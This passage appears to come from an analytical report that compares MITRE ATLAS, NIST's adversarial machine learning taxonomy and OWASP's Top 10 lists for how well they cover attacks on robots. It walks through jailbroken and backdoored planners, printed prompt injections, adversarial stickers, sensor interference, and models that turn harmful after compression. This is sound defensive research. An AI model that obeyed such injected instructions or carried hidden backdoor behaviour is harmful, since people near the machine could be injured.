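Other sources give different totals. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for the November 2025 release, while EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, gives 170. Both may be right. The 2026.07 release has 178 techniques and sub-techniques combined, so EC-Council probably counted both in a slightly older release, while Vectra AI probably counted only techniques. ATLAS has also grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives only 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for the September 2025 release.

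An attacker may skip some of the tactics or return to others.

| Tactic | Identifier | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | AML.TA0002 | Learn how the target uses AI |
| Resource Development | AML.TA0003 | Make, buy or steal tools, accounts and equipment |
| Initial Access | AML.TA0004 | Gain a first foothold in the system |
| AI Model Access | AML.TA0000 | Reach the model, directly or indirectly |
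| Execution | AML.TA0005 | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | AML.TA0006 | Keep access after a restart or password change |
| Privilege Escalation | AML.TA0012 | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | AML.TA0007 | Avoid detection |
| Credential Access | AML.TA0013 | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | AML.TA0008 | Explore the system from inside |
| Lateral Movement | AML.TA0015 | Move on to other systems |
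| Collection | AML.TA0009 | Gather models, data and related information |
| AI Attack Staging | AML.TA0001 | Prepare an attack on the model |
| Command and Control | AML.TA0014 | Send orders to systems already broken into |
| Exfiltration | AML.TA0010 | Get stolen data out |
| Impact | AML.TA0011 | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data |

Fourteen of these tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to attacking a learned model, because the attacker has to gain access to the model and often has to compute an input in advance.

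Each technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0043 for Craft Adversarial Data. A sub-technique adds three digits, as in AML.T0043.004 for Insert Backdoor Trigger. The rest of the entry consists of a description, dates, a maturity level, a list of platforms and sometimes a link to an ATT&CK technique. Only 37 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques have such a link, and most of those are ordinary intrusion methods that also work against AI systems, such as phishing or using a stolen password.

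The link can go out of date when ATT&CK changes. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. ATLAS still had the single tactic three months later. The file also contains a few errors. For example, Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion are separate techniques in ATLAS, but both link to the same ATT&CK technique. These errors hardly affect human readers, but MITRE also supplies the data in formats for security software, which would follow the wrong link.

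### The maturity field

The maturity field records how much evidence there is that a technique works. MITRE rates a technique *Feasible*, the lowest level, if it has been shown to work in a research or academic setting, *Demonstrated* if it has worked in a realistic exercise or demonstration, and *Realized* if attackers have used it in real incidents.

| Maturity | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
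| Feasible | 18 | Tampering with the supply of AI hardware |
| Demonstrated | 92 | Physical Environment Access |
| Realized | 68 | Generating malicious commands with a language model, which the hacking group APT28 has done |

ATLAS has a maturity field, so it can accept an attack that has only worked in a laboratory and label it as such. This partly makes up for the shortage of confirmed attacks on robots. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists a maturity filter among recent additions, so a company can view only the techniques that real attackers have used.

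A company that hid everything rated below Realized, though, would miss at least one well-documented type of fraud. MITRE rates deepfake phishing as only Feasible, which is hard to believe because the same entry refers to several reported incidents, including a fake video call that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

ATLAS also assigns each technique a single maturity rating, whatever the target. Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) is rated Realized, but its description is about malware detectors and face or voice checks, so the rating is not evidence that anyone has maliciously fooled a robot's camera.

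### The platforms field

The platforms field lists the kinds of system a technique applies to. Across all 178 entries, MITRE uses four values: Enterprise (an organisation's ordinary computers and accounts), Predictive AI (systems that sort or score their inputs), Generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and Agentic AI (systems that act through software tools). None is for robots, vehicles or embodied AI.

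A robot with a language-model planner fits reasonably well under the Agentic AI platform in ATLAS. Twenty-seven entries apply only to that platform, but they are about tools that read email, search documents, run code or change files. The planner might instead use tools that move the robot, such as "walk forward" and "close gripper", and ATLAS has no examples of these.

A vision-language-action model is harder to assign to a platform, because it produces movements rather than image labels or text. The choice matters because MITRE lists the two main entries for an adversarial patch, Craft Adversarial Data and Evade AI Model, under Predictive AI only. An engineer who classed the robot as agentic and filtered for that platform would miss both.

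The same engineer would miss Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003), the entry on stickers and laser pointers, because ATLAS lists Enterprise as its only platform. The entry has that label because it falls under Acquire Infrastructure, beside internet domains and cloud servers. That placement makes sense for describing how attackers obtain equipment, but a robot maker is unlikely to look there.

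### Case studies

The case studies describe particular attacks. MITRE counted 33 in September 2025, and EC-Council gives 57, which it calls real-world. CyberDefenders goes further, calling them real attacks on real systems. In the file, MITRE labels each case either an *Incident* or an *Exercise*, a distinction that both descriptions obscure.

In the VirusTotal Poisoning incident (AML.CS0002), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed that someone had submitted many samples of one ransomware family to a popular virus-sharing service within a short time. The unknown person had used a program to produce mutated versions of an original file. Some of these didn't run but still received the family's label. Anyone who trained a malware detector on the service's data risked training it on these bad samples.

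The first case in the file (AML.CS0000) is an exercise, which researchers at Palo Alto Networks carried out in 2020 against a detector for the traffic between malware and its controllers. The description is short but easy to break into ATLAS's techniques:

1. The researchers started from a published paper about a similar detector. An attacker doing this would be using Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000).
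2. They built a model on data similar to that of their company's production model and got similar performance. ATLAS has an entry for this kind of stand-in, called Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005).
3. They altered samples of malicious traffic, which is Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043).
4. They queried the model with each altered sample and adjusted the sample after seeing the answer. This checking is Verify Attack (AML.T0042).
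5. They stopped when the model no longer recognised the traffic, which is Evade AI Model (AML.T0015).

This test was useful, but the company's own staff ran it on a model similar to its production model, which is quite different from a real attack on a deployed system.

The exercise ends when the detector misclassifies the malware's traffic. At that point the malware attack is nearly complete, because the traffic gets through. An attack on a robot must also cause physical movement after the model has been fooled.

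### The entries about the physical world

Under MITRE's definition of AI Model Access, an attacker's access can range from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where the model's data comes from. Anybody who can stand in front of a warehouse cart therefore has some access to its model.

The definition of Initial Access is also broad enough to cover a robot. The target may be "an edge device such as a sensor platform", with its AI on board or in the cloud. An edge device is a computer that processes data where it is produced instead of in a data centre. The techniques for gaining this access are less suited to robots, since they largely involve stolen accounts, infected software packages, phishing and programs exposed to the internet.

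Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) is the central entry. If a model uses data from the real world, an attacker can influence the model by changing the environment where that data is collected. According to MITRE, the attacker can then carry out modified versions of attacks designed for digital access.

The ATLAS entry on physical attacks is correct but very thin. It doesn't mention a camera, a road sign or a machine, whereas the entry on jailbreaks lists nine prompt-writing strategies and then discusses automated methods. The hardest part of a physical attack is making a printed pattern work from changing distances and angles. The entry covers this only with the word "modified", and none of the five sub-techniques of Craft Adversarial Data explains how to do it. A tester would need another source to learn how to try a physical attack.

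MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, has even less on this technique. Its page, *Physical Environment Access*, repeats the definition and has a notice that nobody has yet defined any artifacts for the technique, with a request for contributions. In D3FEND, artifacts are the files, devices and other objects that connect an attack to its defences, so the page doesn't link to any defences.

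The sub-technique Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) covers preparation for both an adversarial patch and one form of sensor interference. The attacker may buy or make adversarial patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises and decoys to confuse the model, or use laser pointers and light bulbs to disrupt the sensors.

In its entry for Verify Attack (AML.T0042), MITRE notes that an attacker can test an attack once, perhaps offline, and then use it against many edge devices that run copies of the same model. In a warehouse fleet of 50 identical carts, every cart would therefore have the same weakness.

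Several mitigations also apply to physical attacks. One is to train models to withstand altered inputs, including physical ones, and another is to detect such inputs before the model uses them. A third is to compare independent sensors, such as cameras, radar and lidar, so that an attacker can't control the result by fooling one of them. This is sensible advice, but Xiao and colleagues found that it doesn't provide complete protection.

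Some of MITRE's general advice fits robots poorly. MITRE suggests considering the cloud instead of edge devices for hosting models, to keep them away from attackers. But a cart that depends on a distant server to recognise pedestrians can't recognise them when the connection drops. The advice to have a human approve an agent's actions works for a planner's list of steps, but no person can approve motor commands many times a second.

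The most promising mitigation for robots is AI Red Team (AML.M0035), a guide to organising mock attacks that MITRE added in July 2026. Under the guide, testers check safety among other properties and consider both digital and physical paths. A team that followed it carefully would probably ask what a robot could hit, even though no technique in ATLAS would prompt the question.

### A sticker attack in ATLAS's terms

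Suppose the cart's maker used a public vision model without changing it, and an attacker wants the cart to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Each step in this invented attack uses a real ATLAS entry.

| What the attacker does | Closest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| Learns from the product documentation what kind of vision model the cart uses | Discover AI Model Family (AML.T0014) |
| Downloads the same model | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001) |
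| Computes a pattern that makes the model misread the sign | White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000) |
| Checks the pattern on the downloaded copy | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) |
| Prints the pattern on stickers | Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) |
| Puts the stickers on the sign | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) |
| Causes the misreading | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| Causes the cart to hit someone | External Harms (AML.T0048) |

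The first seven steps fit well, and a defender could use them to look for places to interrupt the attack. For example, the maker could disclose less about the model, or the warehouse could inspect its signs.

ATLAS has no techniques for the steps between the last two rows of the table. For the misreading to cause a collision, the planner has to act on the wrong sign, the controller has to keep the wheels turning, and any emergency stop on the cart has to fail to prevent the collision. An engineer who worked only from the table might try to improve the vision model and never think of fitting a bumper that cuts the power.

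### Movement, safety stops and injury

No technique or sub-technique in the 2026.07 release describes changing a machine's movement, disabling a safety stop or injuring someone. Each of these does have a related entry that a reader could interpret broadly enough to include it.

The ATLAS technique closest to making a robot move is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), in which an attacker gets an agent to use tools it has access to. When Robey and colleagues jailbroke the Go2 robot dog, they made its planner call functions that moved its legs, which in software terms is a tool call. The consequences MITRE discusses are higher privileges, access to sensitive data and the running of arbitrary instructions, but a robot's tool call can also physically harm people near it.

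The nearest technique for safety stops is Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), which covers turning off settings that keep an agent from doing something harmful without human approval. The description refers to harm to the user's computer system. Someone could file the Go2's disabled obstacle avoidance under this technique by treating obstacle avoidance as a setting, but a reader who hadn't already thought of that attack wouldn't get the idea from the entry.

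Injury would fall under External Harms (AML.T0048), which covers harm outside the system the attacker has abused. Its five sub-techniques are financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of AI intellectual property. Financial harm includes property lost through theft, fraud or extortion, so a smashed shelf doesn't really fit. The example of societal harm is children seeing vulgar content. User harm "may encompass a variety of harm types", but the description names only financial and reputational harm.

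If a robot crushes its operator's hand, the injury can count as user harm. A bystander's injury is harder to classify, because the bystander isn't a user and one injury seems too small to count as societal harm. It still falls under the main entry, which includes harm to the general public.

### The 18 grades

The grades are based on the tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and mitigations, not on the case studies, each of which records a single event. Counting the case studies might raise some grades where a case involved a camera or other sensor.

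| Attack | Way in | Manipulation of the model | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | General: direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000) | General: LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | General: External Harms (AML.T0048) |
| Backdoored planner | General: supply chain compromise of a model (AML.T0010.003) | General: Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | General: External Harms |
| Printed instruction | General: Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | General: indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | General: External Harms |
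| Adversarial patch | Named: Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) | General: Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | General: External Harms |
| Sensor interference | Named: Physical Countermeasures | General: Physical Environment Access | General: External Harms |
| Software takeover | General: Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | Absent | General: External Harms |

That makes two cells named, 15 general and one absent.

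The jailbreak row also copes fairly well with the RoboHarm results, because direct prompt injection includes a user who simply misuses the model.

In the backdoor row, MITRE covers both halves of the attack, because the parent entry, Manipulate AI Model, describes malicious behaviour that appears only for selected inputs. The more specific entry on inserting a trigger applies only to predictive AI and describes a "perceptual" trigger. That description would fit a mark in an image better than the unusual word that activated the backdoor in Al Nahian and colleagues' kitchen robot.

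The printed instruction was the hardest attack to grade. Its way in is graded general because nothing in ATLAS would lead a tester to try leaving a note in front of a camera. The entries on hidden instructions cover websites, databases, shared documents, image files and invoices. Someone could reasonably grade the way in as named, because leaving such a note uses the physical environment. Adding a sentence to ATLAS about text in a camera's view would change the grade.

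ATLAS has a named entry for sensor interference that covers laser pointers and light bulbs but doesn't mention sound or radio waves. The entry describes disrupting or degrading a sensor, which suggests blinding it. Only the broad wording about modifying data during collection covers the subtler problem of a gyroscope that reports a believable but false rotation.

ATLAS is an awkward fit for software takeovers like the one that affected Unitree's robots. Its closest technique for gaining access covers programs exposed to the internet, but the UniPwn flaw was in a Bluetooth connection. ATLAS also has no entry for an intruder who sends commands in the model's place. The closest is a poisoned agent tool, whose hidden code can do something the model's output didn't specify, but the model still has to call the tool.

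The last column makes ATLAS's coverage look better than it is, because all six grades depend on External Harms, an entry so broad that almost any bad outcome would fit. A reader who thinks such a broad entry shouldn't count would mark the whole column absent, which would leave ATLAS with seven empty cells instead of one.

### Whether the narrow scope makes sense

People who defend ATLAS usually say that it does a limited job properly. CyberDefenders describes it as adversary-centred and evidence-based, with every technique supported by published research or a documented incident. A list of everything that could go wrong with a robot would be longer and more speculative, and much of it wouldn't involve an attacker.

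MITRE also expects people to use ATLAS together with ATT&CK. The entry on stealing data by ordinary hacking is two sentences long, and the second refers the reader to ATT&CK. On this view, the empty cell for software takeover isn't a fault, because breaking into a computer is ATT&CK's subject. The boundary between the two also keeps changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, added techniques to its Enterprise section that target or use AI.

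A defender of ATLAS could also argue that a jailbreak is the same technique whether the model controls a robot or answers customers, and that separate entries for every kind of target would soon make the catalogue unusable.

The absence from ATLAS of a technique for causing harmful movement reflects a choice about what to cover rather than a lack of evidence. ATLAS has four entries on running up a victim's computing bill, and MITRE rates all four as Feasible. The evidence that a jailbroken planner can make a robot move is at least as good, because Robey and colleagues did it with the Go2. A technique for causing harmful movement would therefore meet ATLAS's own standard for inclusion today.

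The division of labour with ATT&CK is a better argument, but ATLAS links only to the Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which covers office computers, servers and cloud services. ATT&CK has a separate part for industrial control systems, which is a more natural place for attacks on machinery. No ATLAS entry links to that part, so a robot's owner has to know that it exists.

A jailbreak doesn't need a second entry for robots, but the physical harm it can lead to needs its own entry, because a robot can hurt someone directly and a chatbot can't. MITRE already divides External Harms by type, with a separate entry for intellectual property theft. Adding a sixth sub-technique for physical harm, with injury and damaged property as examples, would change the last column of the grades from general to named without making ATLAS noticeably longer. ATLAS would still lack techniques for moving a machine or defeating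 its safety stop, which would take more work to add.

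## The NIST taxonomy of adversarial machine learning

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies an attack on a learned model by its stage and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. ATLAS instead describes the series of steps an intruder takes.

This works well for attacks that fool a robot's model. The taxonomy covers stickers on road signs in more detail than ATLAS does, and it can also classify attacks published later. But the values describe the AI system, not its surroundings. Two attacks can have identical values even if one makes a cart brake too early and the other makes it hit somebody.

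The formal name of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is NIST AI 100-2 E2025. NIST published the first edition in January 2024 and the current one in March 2025. NIST's web page for the taxonomy showed no later edition in November 2026, although NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list adversarial machine learning among the agency's AI projects.

### Predictive and generative AI

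Like ATLAS, the taxonomy separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Vassilev and colleagues list attacker goals and capabilities separately for each type, because generative models face some attacks that older classifiers don't, such as prompt injection.

The 2025 edition added an index that gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. The index contains 23 attack identifiers under five headings. Four of the headings are attackers' goals, but the fifth, supply chain attacks, is a route by which attackers reach a system. In his slides on the new edition, Vassilev explains that the index lets people refer to individual attacks precisely and helps companies build products that check compliance.

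Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) appears under three different goals, so readers can't tell from the identifier alone what the attacker wanted. Jailbreaks share NISTAML.018 with other direct prompting attacks. NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017 appear in the body of the document but not in the index. On its web page, NIST acknowledges an error on the index's first page but doesn't describe it.

### Stages and goals

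An attack can happen during the training stage or during the deployment stage, when people are using the model. Generative models are usually pre-trained on a very large dataset and then fine-tuned for a particular job, often by a different company. If a robot maker fine-tunes another company's model, an attack on the original can carry over to the new version. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training.

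The taxonomy has four goals, and the warehouse cart can illustrate all of them.

An *availability breakdown* stops other people or programs from using the system promptly and reliably. One type, the energy-latency attack, uses inputs that make a model do far more computation than usual, which slows it down and heats the hardware. A cart under this attack might detect a pedestrian too late, or run out of battery in the middle of an aisle.

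An *integrity violation* makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. For example, the cart reads the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

A *privacy compromise* reveals restricted information about the model or its training data. A competitor might query the cart's vision model to learn whether its maker trained it on photographs of a particular warehouse. Vassilev and colleagues also count model theft as a privacy compromise, though they note that security specialists would normally use the word "confidentiality".

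*Misuse enablement* applies only to generative AI. The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system, for example by getting the cart's planner to accept an order to run someone down. The 2024 edition called this class "abuse". Vassilev says in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that the new name covers a wider range of exploits and matches other standards.

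### Capabilities

The predictive half has six capabilities and the generative half has four. Three appear in both, which leaves seven different ones.

| Capability | Type of AI | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Add or change training examples | Buy web domains that a public dataset links to, and replace their content |
| Model control | Both | Change the model's parameters | Offer other developers a ready-made model with a backdoor |
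| Source code control | Predictive | Change the training program or its libraries | Tamper with the random numbers used in training |
| Label limit | Predictive | Add training examples without choosing their labels | Submit a file to a service that labels malware with antivirus software |
| Testing data control | Predictive | Alter inputs at the time of use | Wear printed glasses frames that fool face recognition |
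| Query access | Both | Send inputs and see the outputs | Adjust an image after each answer until the label changes |
| Resource control | Generative | Change material that the model reads while working | Send an email that tells an email assistant to forward it to every contact |

"Label limit" is an odd name for a capability because it describes something the attacker can't do, which is control the labels. The term is still useful because more people can carry out an attack that doesn't require this control.

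Model control includes fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. Anyone who can download a planner's parameters could do this at home and then install the result on a robot. The attack has a glossary entry but no identifier in the index, and robot makers should probably worry about it more than the missing identifier suggests.

### Knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues call white-box knowledge, which includes the training data, a very strong assumption that researchers make mainly to test defences against the worst case. The assumption is more realistic for a robot built on a public model, because an attacker can download the same model, although its training data may still be secret.

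An attacker with partial, or gray-box, knowledge may know the design of a model but not its parameters, or know both but not the training data. Another common assumption is that the attacker has data similar to the training data and knows which features of the input the model uses.

Black-box attackers cannot see the model's internals. If the model outputs a confidence score, they can change an image slightly and see whether the score falls. If it outputs only a label, they can search for the point at which the label changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model and compute a white-box attack on it. The attack often transfers to the real target because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between categories.

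Real attackers may not need the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. These used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and showed no sign of optimisation methods. The face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else.

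The label "black-box" covers both an attacker who makes 900 careful queries and one who wears a mask without first testing whether it works. A warehouse could detect the first attacker from the queries but would have to catch the second at the door.

### Coding the six attacks

The six test attacks aren't in the taxonomy, so the values below come from applying its definitions to the published experiments.

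| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | Deployment | Misuse | Query access | Black-box for the Go2 robot dog |
| Backdoored planner | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Training data or model control, plus query access for the trigger | Gray-box or white-box |
| Printed instruction | Deployment | Integrity | Resource control, loosely | Black-box |
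| Adversarial patch | Deployment | Integrity, or availability if the arm freezes | Testing data control | White-box, or black-box with a substitute model |
| Sensor interference | Deployment | Integrity or availability | Testing data control, loosely | Black-box for the model |
| Software takeover | None | None | None | None |

The coding shows some differences between experiments that are not clear from a technique's name. RoboPAIR, for example, is coded with a different level of attacker knowledge for each of its three targets. The Go2 result is the most worrying because the attacker needed the least knowledge.

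The backdoor is the only attack in the table with two stages, so a robot's owner has two chances to stop it, by checking the supplier's model or by controlling who can give the robot orders.

Some very different attacks get the same values in the taxonomy. A black-box patch and a burst of ultrasound aimed at a gyroscope can both be deployment-stage integrity violations through testing data control. The attacks require different equipment, a printer and a speaker, and a defence against one would probably not help against the other. The gyroscope attacker also has to know a lot about the sensor, which the taxonomy can't record because its knowledge values only cover the machine learning system.

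### Signs, bystanders and VLAs

Someone who tapes a note to a warehouse wall never queries the cart's model or sees its answer, and can't change its parameters. Resource control is the closest capability, if a wall counts as something the model reads, but its definition gives documents and web pages as examples.

Testing data control fits a sticker better, because Vassilev and colleagues include stickers on road signs among their examples of evasion. But an attacker who uses a sticker controls only part of the input, since the cart takes the photograph and its movement determines the distance and angle. An attacker who can edit the image inside the cart controls every pixel, and the taxonomy classifies this as testing data control too. ATLAS has a separate technique, Physical Environment Access, for attacks through the surroundings.

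A bystander's injury is harder to fit into the scheme, because a broken leg is not a loss of the model's availability, integrity or privacy. An analyst can record the cart's misreading as an integrity violation, but would record the same violation if the cart had stopped harmlessly in the wrong place.

Misuse comes closer to covering dangerous orders to robots, since its definition refers to restrictions on outputs that could harm other people. But an attack counts as misuse only if the attacker circumvents such a restriction, so the category, like a jailbreak entry, leaves out dangerous orders to a robot that has no restrictions.

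VLAs are as hard to place in the NIST taxonomy, which is divided into predictive and generative AI, as they are among ATLAS's platforms. The index lists evasion only under predictive AI and prompt injection only under generative AI, but a VLA may be vulnerable to both. An engineer who classed a VLA as generative and read only that half would miss the material on stickers. Vassilev and colleagues do write that many attacks on predictive AI also apply to generative models, but their examples are poisoning and model extraction, not evasion.

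The definition of evasion also refers to changing a model's classification of an input, which doesn't describe an attack that changes a robot's movement. The glossary's definition of an adversarial example fits better, because it covers inputs that cause either misclassification or "misbehavior".

### What the document contains on machines

| Subject | Pages | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 | Altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes |
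| Lidar and infrared | 9 | Named as kinds of image data |
| Physically realizable attacks | 13 and 16 | Printed glasses frames, stickers on road signs, and patterns that survive a change of viewpoint |
| Industrial plant | 19–20 | Poisoning the program that watches a plant for attacks |
| Physical triggers | 23 | Sunglasses and earrings that activate a backdoor in face recognition |
| Agents | 1, 39 and 54 | Models that browse the web, run code or call other tools |
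| Multimodal models | 10 and 58–59 | Attacks on one or several kinds of input |
| Compressed models | 59 | Weaknesses of models that run on small devices |
| Safety | 60 | Resistance to attacks as one part of AI safety |
| Robots | None | None |

The passage on physically realizable attacks is the most useful for a robot tester. According to that passage, an object detector is harder to fool than a classifier because it examines many regions of an image at different scales, and the attack has to work on all of them.

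The industrial example is the closest to sensor interference, although the attack targets the monitoring model rather than the machinery. Some plants use a learned model to detect attacks and retrain it on recent sensor data because the plant's normal behaviour drifts over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to ignore a later attack.

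The NIST taxonomy devotes about half a page to agents. Its glossary defines an agent as software that interacts with its environment and takes actions towards a goal, a definition broad enough to include a robot's planner. Vassilev and colleagues describe the added dangers of running an attacker's code and stealing data. They mention possible safety violations on an earlier page but give no example.

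According to the pages on multimodal models, adding a second kind of input doesn't automatically make a model more robust. An attack on the images alone can succeed while the text remains intact, and researchers have also built attacks on several inputs at once. A robot's different inputs therefore won't necessarily check each other, which is consistent with what Xiao and colleagues found about combining sensors.

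Robot makers may also need to compress a model to fit it on an onboard computer, typically by storing its parameters as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The rounding can make the model easier to attack. Researchers have produced language models that appear harmless at full precision and become harmful after compression. A company that tested only the full model and then installed the compressed one would miss the harmful behavior.

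### The 18 grades

| Attack | Way in | Manipulation of the model | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | General: query access | General: jailbreak (NISTAML.018) | General: misuse enablement |
| Backdoored planner | General: supply chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | General: backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Absent |
| Printed instruction | General: resource control | General: indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | General: integrity violation |
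| Adversarial patch | Named: physically realizable attacks | Named: evasion (NISTAML.022) | General: integrity violation |
| Sensor interference | General: testing data control | General: evasion | General: integrity violation |
| Software takeover | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The taxonomy therefore has two named cells, 12 general and four absent, while ATLAS has two named, 15 general and one absent.

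Software takeover explains most of the difference, because platform attacks are outside the taxonomy's chosen scope.

The grades in the last column depend on whether the robot fails at its task or injures someone. An integrity violation means the system works against its intended purpose, which covers an arm that misses or a cart that goes to the wrong place but doesn't describe an injury. The jailbreak gets a general grade only because the definition of misuse mentions harm to others. The backdoored planner doesn't get that grade, although someone could reasonably argue that a kitchen robot that cuts its owner's hand is also failing at its task.

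Two of the adversarial patch's grades are arguable. Its manipulation step is graded "named" because the evasion entry discusses real road signs and changing camera views, though a stricter grader would object that these attacks change a label rather than a movement. Its physical result would rise to "named" if the swerving vehicles on page 1 counted, but they appear in the introduction, outside any entry.

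### Whether the abstraction is worth it

The best argument for an abstract scheme is that it goes out of date slowly. Samarakoon and colleagues published their printed-note attack in 2026, after the current edition of the taxonomy, but the attack still fits under indirect prompt injection. That entry also lists one of the defences that helped in their study, telling a model to ignore instructions in untrusted material, though it mainly addresses websites and documents.

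A robot maker could also use the attacker capabilities to plan tests for attacks that nobody has invented yet. For the warehouse cart, visitors can change what the camera sees, workers can give orders, and the model's supplier can alter its parameters. The maker can ask what each group could do with that access. A catalogue of known techniques is less useful for this because it starts from attacks that somebody has already carried out or demonstrated.

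The document's most useful advice for robots, also general, is to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. For a cart, this would mean a speed limit and an emergency stop that don't depend on the model. Vassilev and colleagues base the advice on a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer therefore doesn't remove the risk.

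The NIST taxonomy doesn't mention speed limits or emergency stops, and using its categories wouldn't lead a tester to consider them. A tester who coded an attack as "deployment, integrity, testing data control, white-box" would still need to know where the attacker can stand, how soon the machine will move and who is in its path. Adding an attacker capability for changing the physical surroundings and an attacker goal of causing physical harm would cover part of this without making the taxonomy much longer. The timing and the people nearby vary by site, so a robot's owner would have to record them separately.

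## The OWASP Top 10 lists for language models and agents

OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes two top-ten lists that apply to a robot whose planner is a large language model (LLM). It released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025) and the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

Both lists treat giving a model more power than its job requires as a risk in itself. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy cover this mainly in their advice on defence. The idea suits robots well because it leads developers to limit what a machine can do before anyone has worked out how to fool it. But the incidents OWASP cites are all about software, and none of the 20 headings refers to movement or injury.

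According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, OWASP divides the two lists by the model's role. The LLM list applies when the model is one component of an application. The agentic list applies once the model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger effects elsewhere. Many incidents fall on the boundary between the lists, so OWASP advises people to read both. Both are necessary for a robot, because its planner acts through tools and may also run on a poisoned model.

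### The ten risks for language models

| Number | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | The model can do damage because it has too many functions, permissions or too much independence |
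| LLM04 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or other component from outside is unsafe or fake |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts the model or the data it learns from or retrieves |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use slows the service, runs up its costs or lets someone copy the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | A person or program relies on a wrong answer that looks credible |
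| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts instructions or other material that only the model should see |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker exploits the similarity search that chooses material for the model |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it properly |

OWASP's definition of **prompt injection** is broader than most. Respan reports that the input can be an image, a sound recording or a tool's output, and that a person needn't be able to read it. The 2026 edition added instructions hidden in images and audio. OWASP also counts jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, so one entry covers both the jailbroken planner and the printed instruction.

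OWASP doesn't expect developers to eliminate prompt injection, because a language model can't keep commands separate from other material the way a database can. In a robot, that material includes whatever is in front of the camera. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP mainly advises developers to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. The NIST taxonomy gives nearly the same advice, which isn't surprising, because NIST's Apostol Vassilev also sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agentic list.

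**Excessive agency** is the most useful entry for a robot maker. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whether that output results from an attack, a badly written prompt or a poor model.

This makes the entry broader than the NIST taxonomy. It would cover the cart that misreads a stop sign in low sun, as long as a language model made the decision to drive. It also covers the RoboHarm results, which didn't depend on a jailbreak. A developer using the entry would ask why the robot could put a screwdriver into a toaster without approval, and wouldn't have to decide whether the request was an attack.

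OWASP gives three root causes and illustrates them with an email assistant. The assistant only needs to summarise messages, but its mail tool can also send them (excessive functionality). It logs in with an account that permits sending (excessive permissions), and it can send messages without the user's approval (excessive autonomy). A malicious email could therefore make it search the inbox and forward private information to the attacker. Removing any one of the three causes would prevent this.

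OWASP defines **improper output handling** (LLM05:2025) as insufficient checking of a model's output before other components receive it. The consequences it lists are attacks on web browsers and servers. Respan summarises OWASP's rule as treating the model like an untrusted user. The same principle applies to robots, where the next component is often the controller. If the planner outputs a position outside the arm's safe working area, the controller should reject it.

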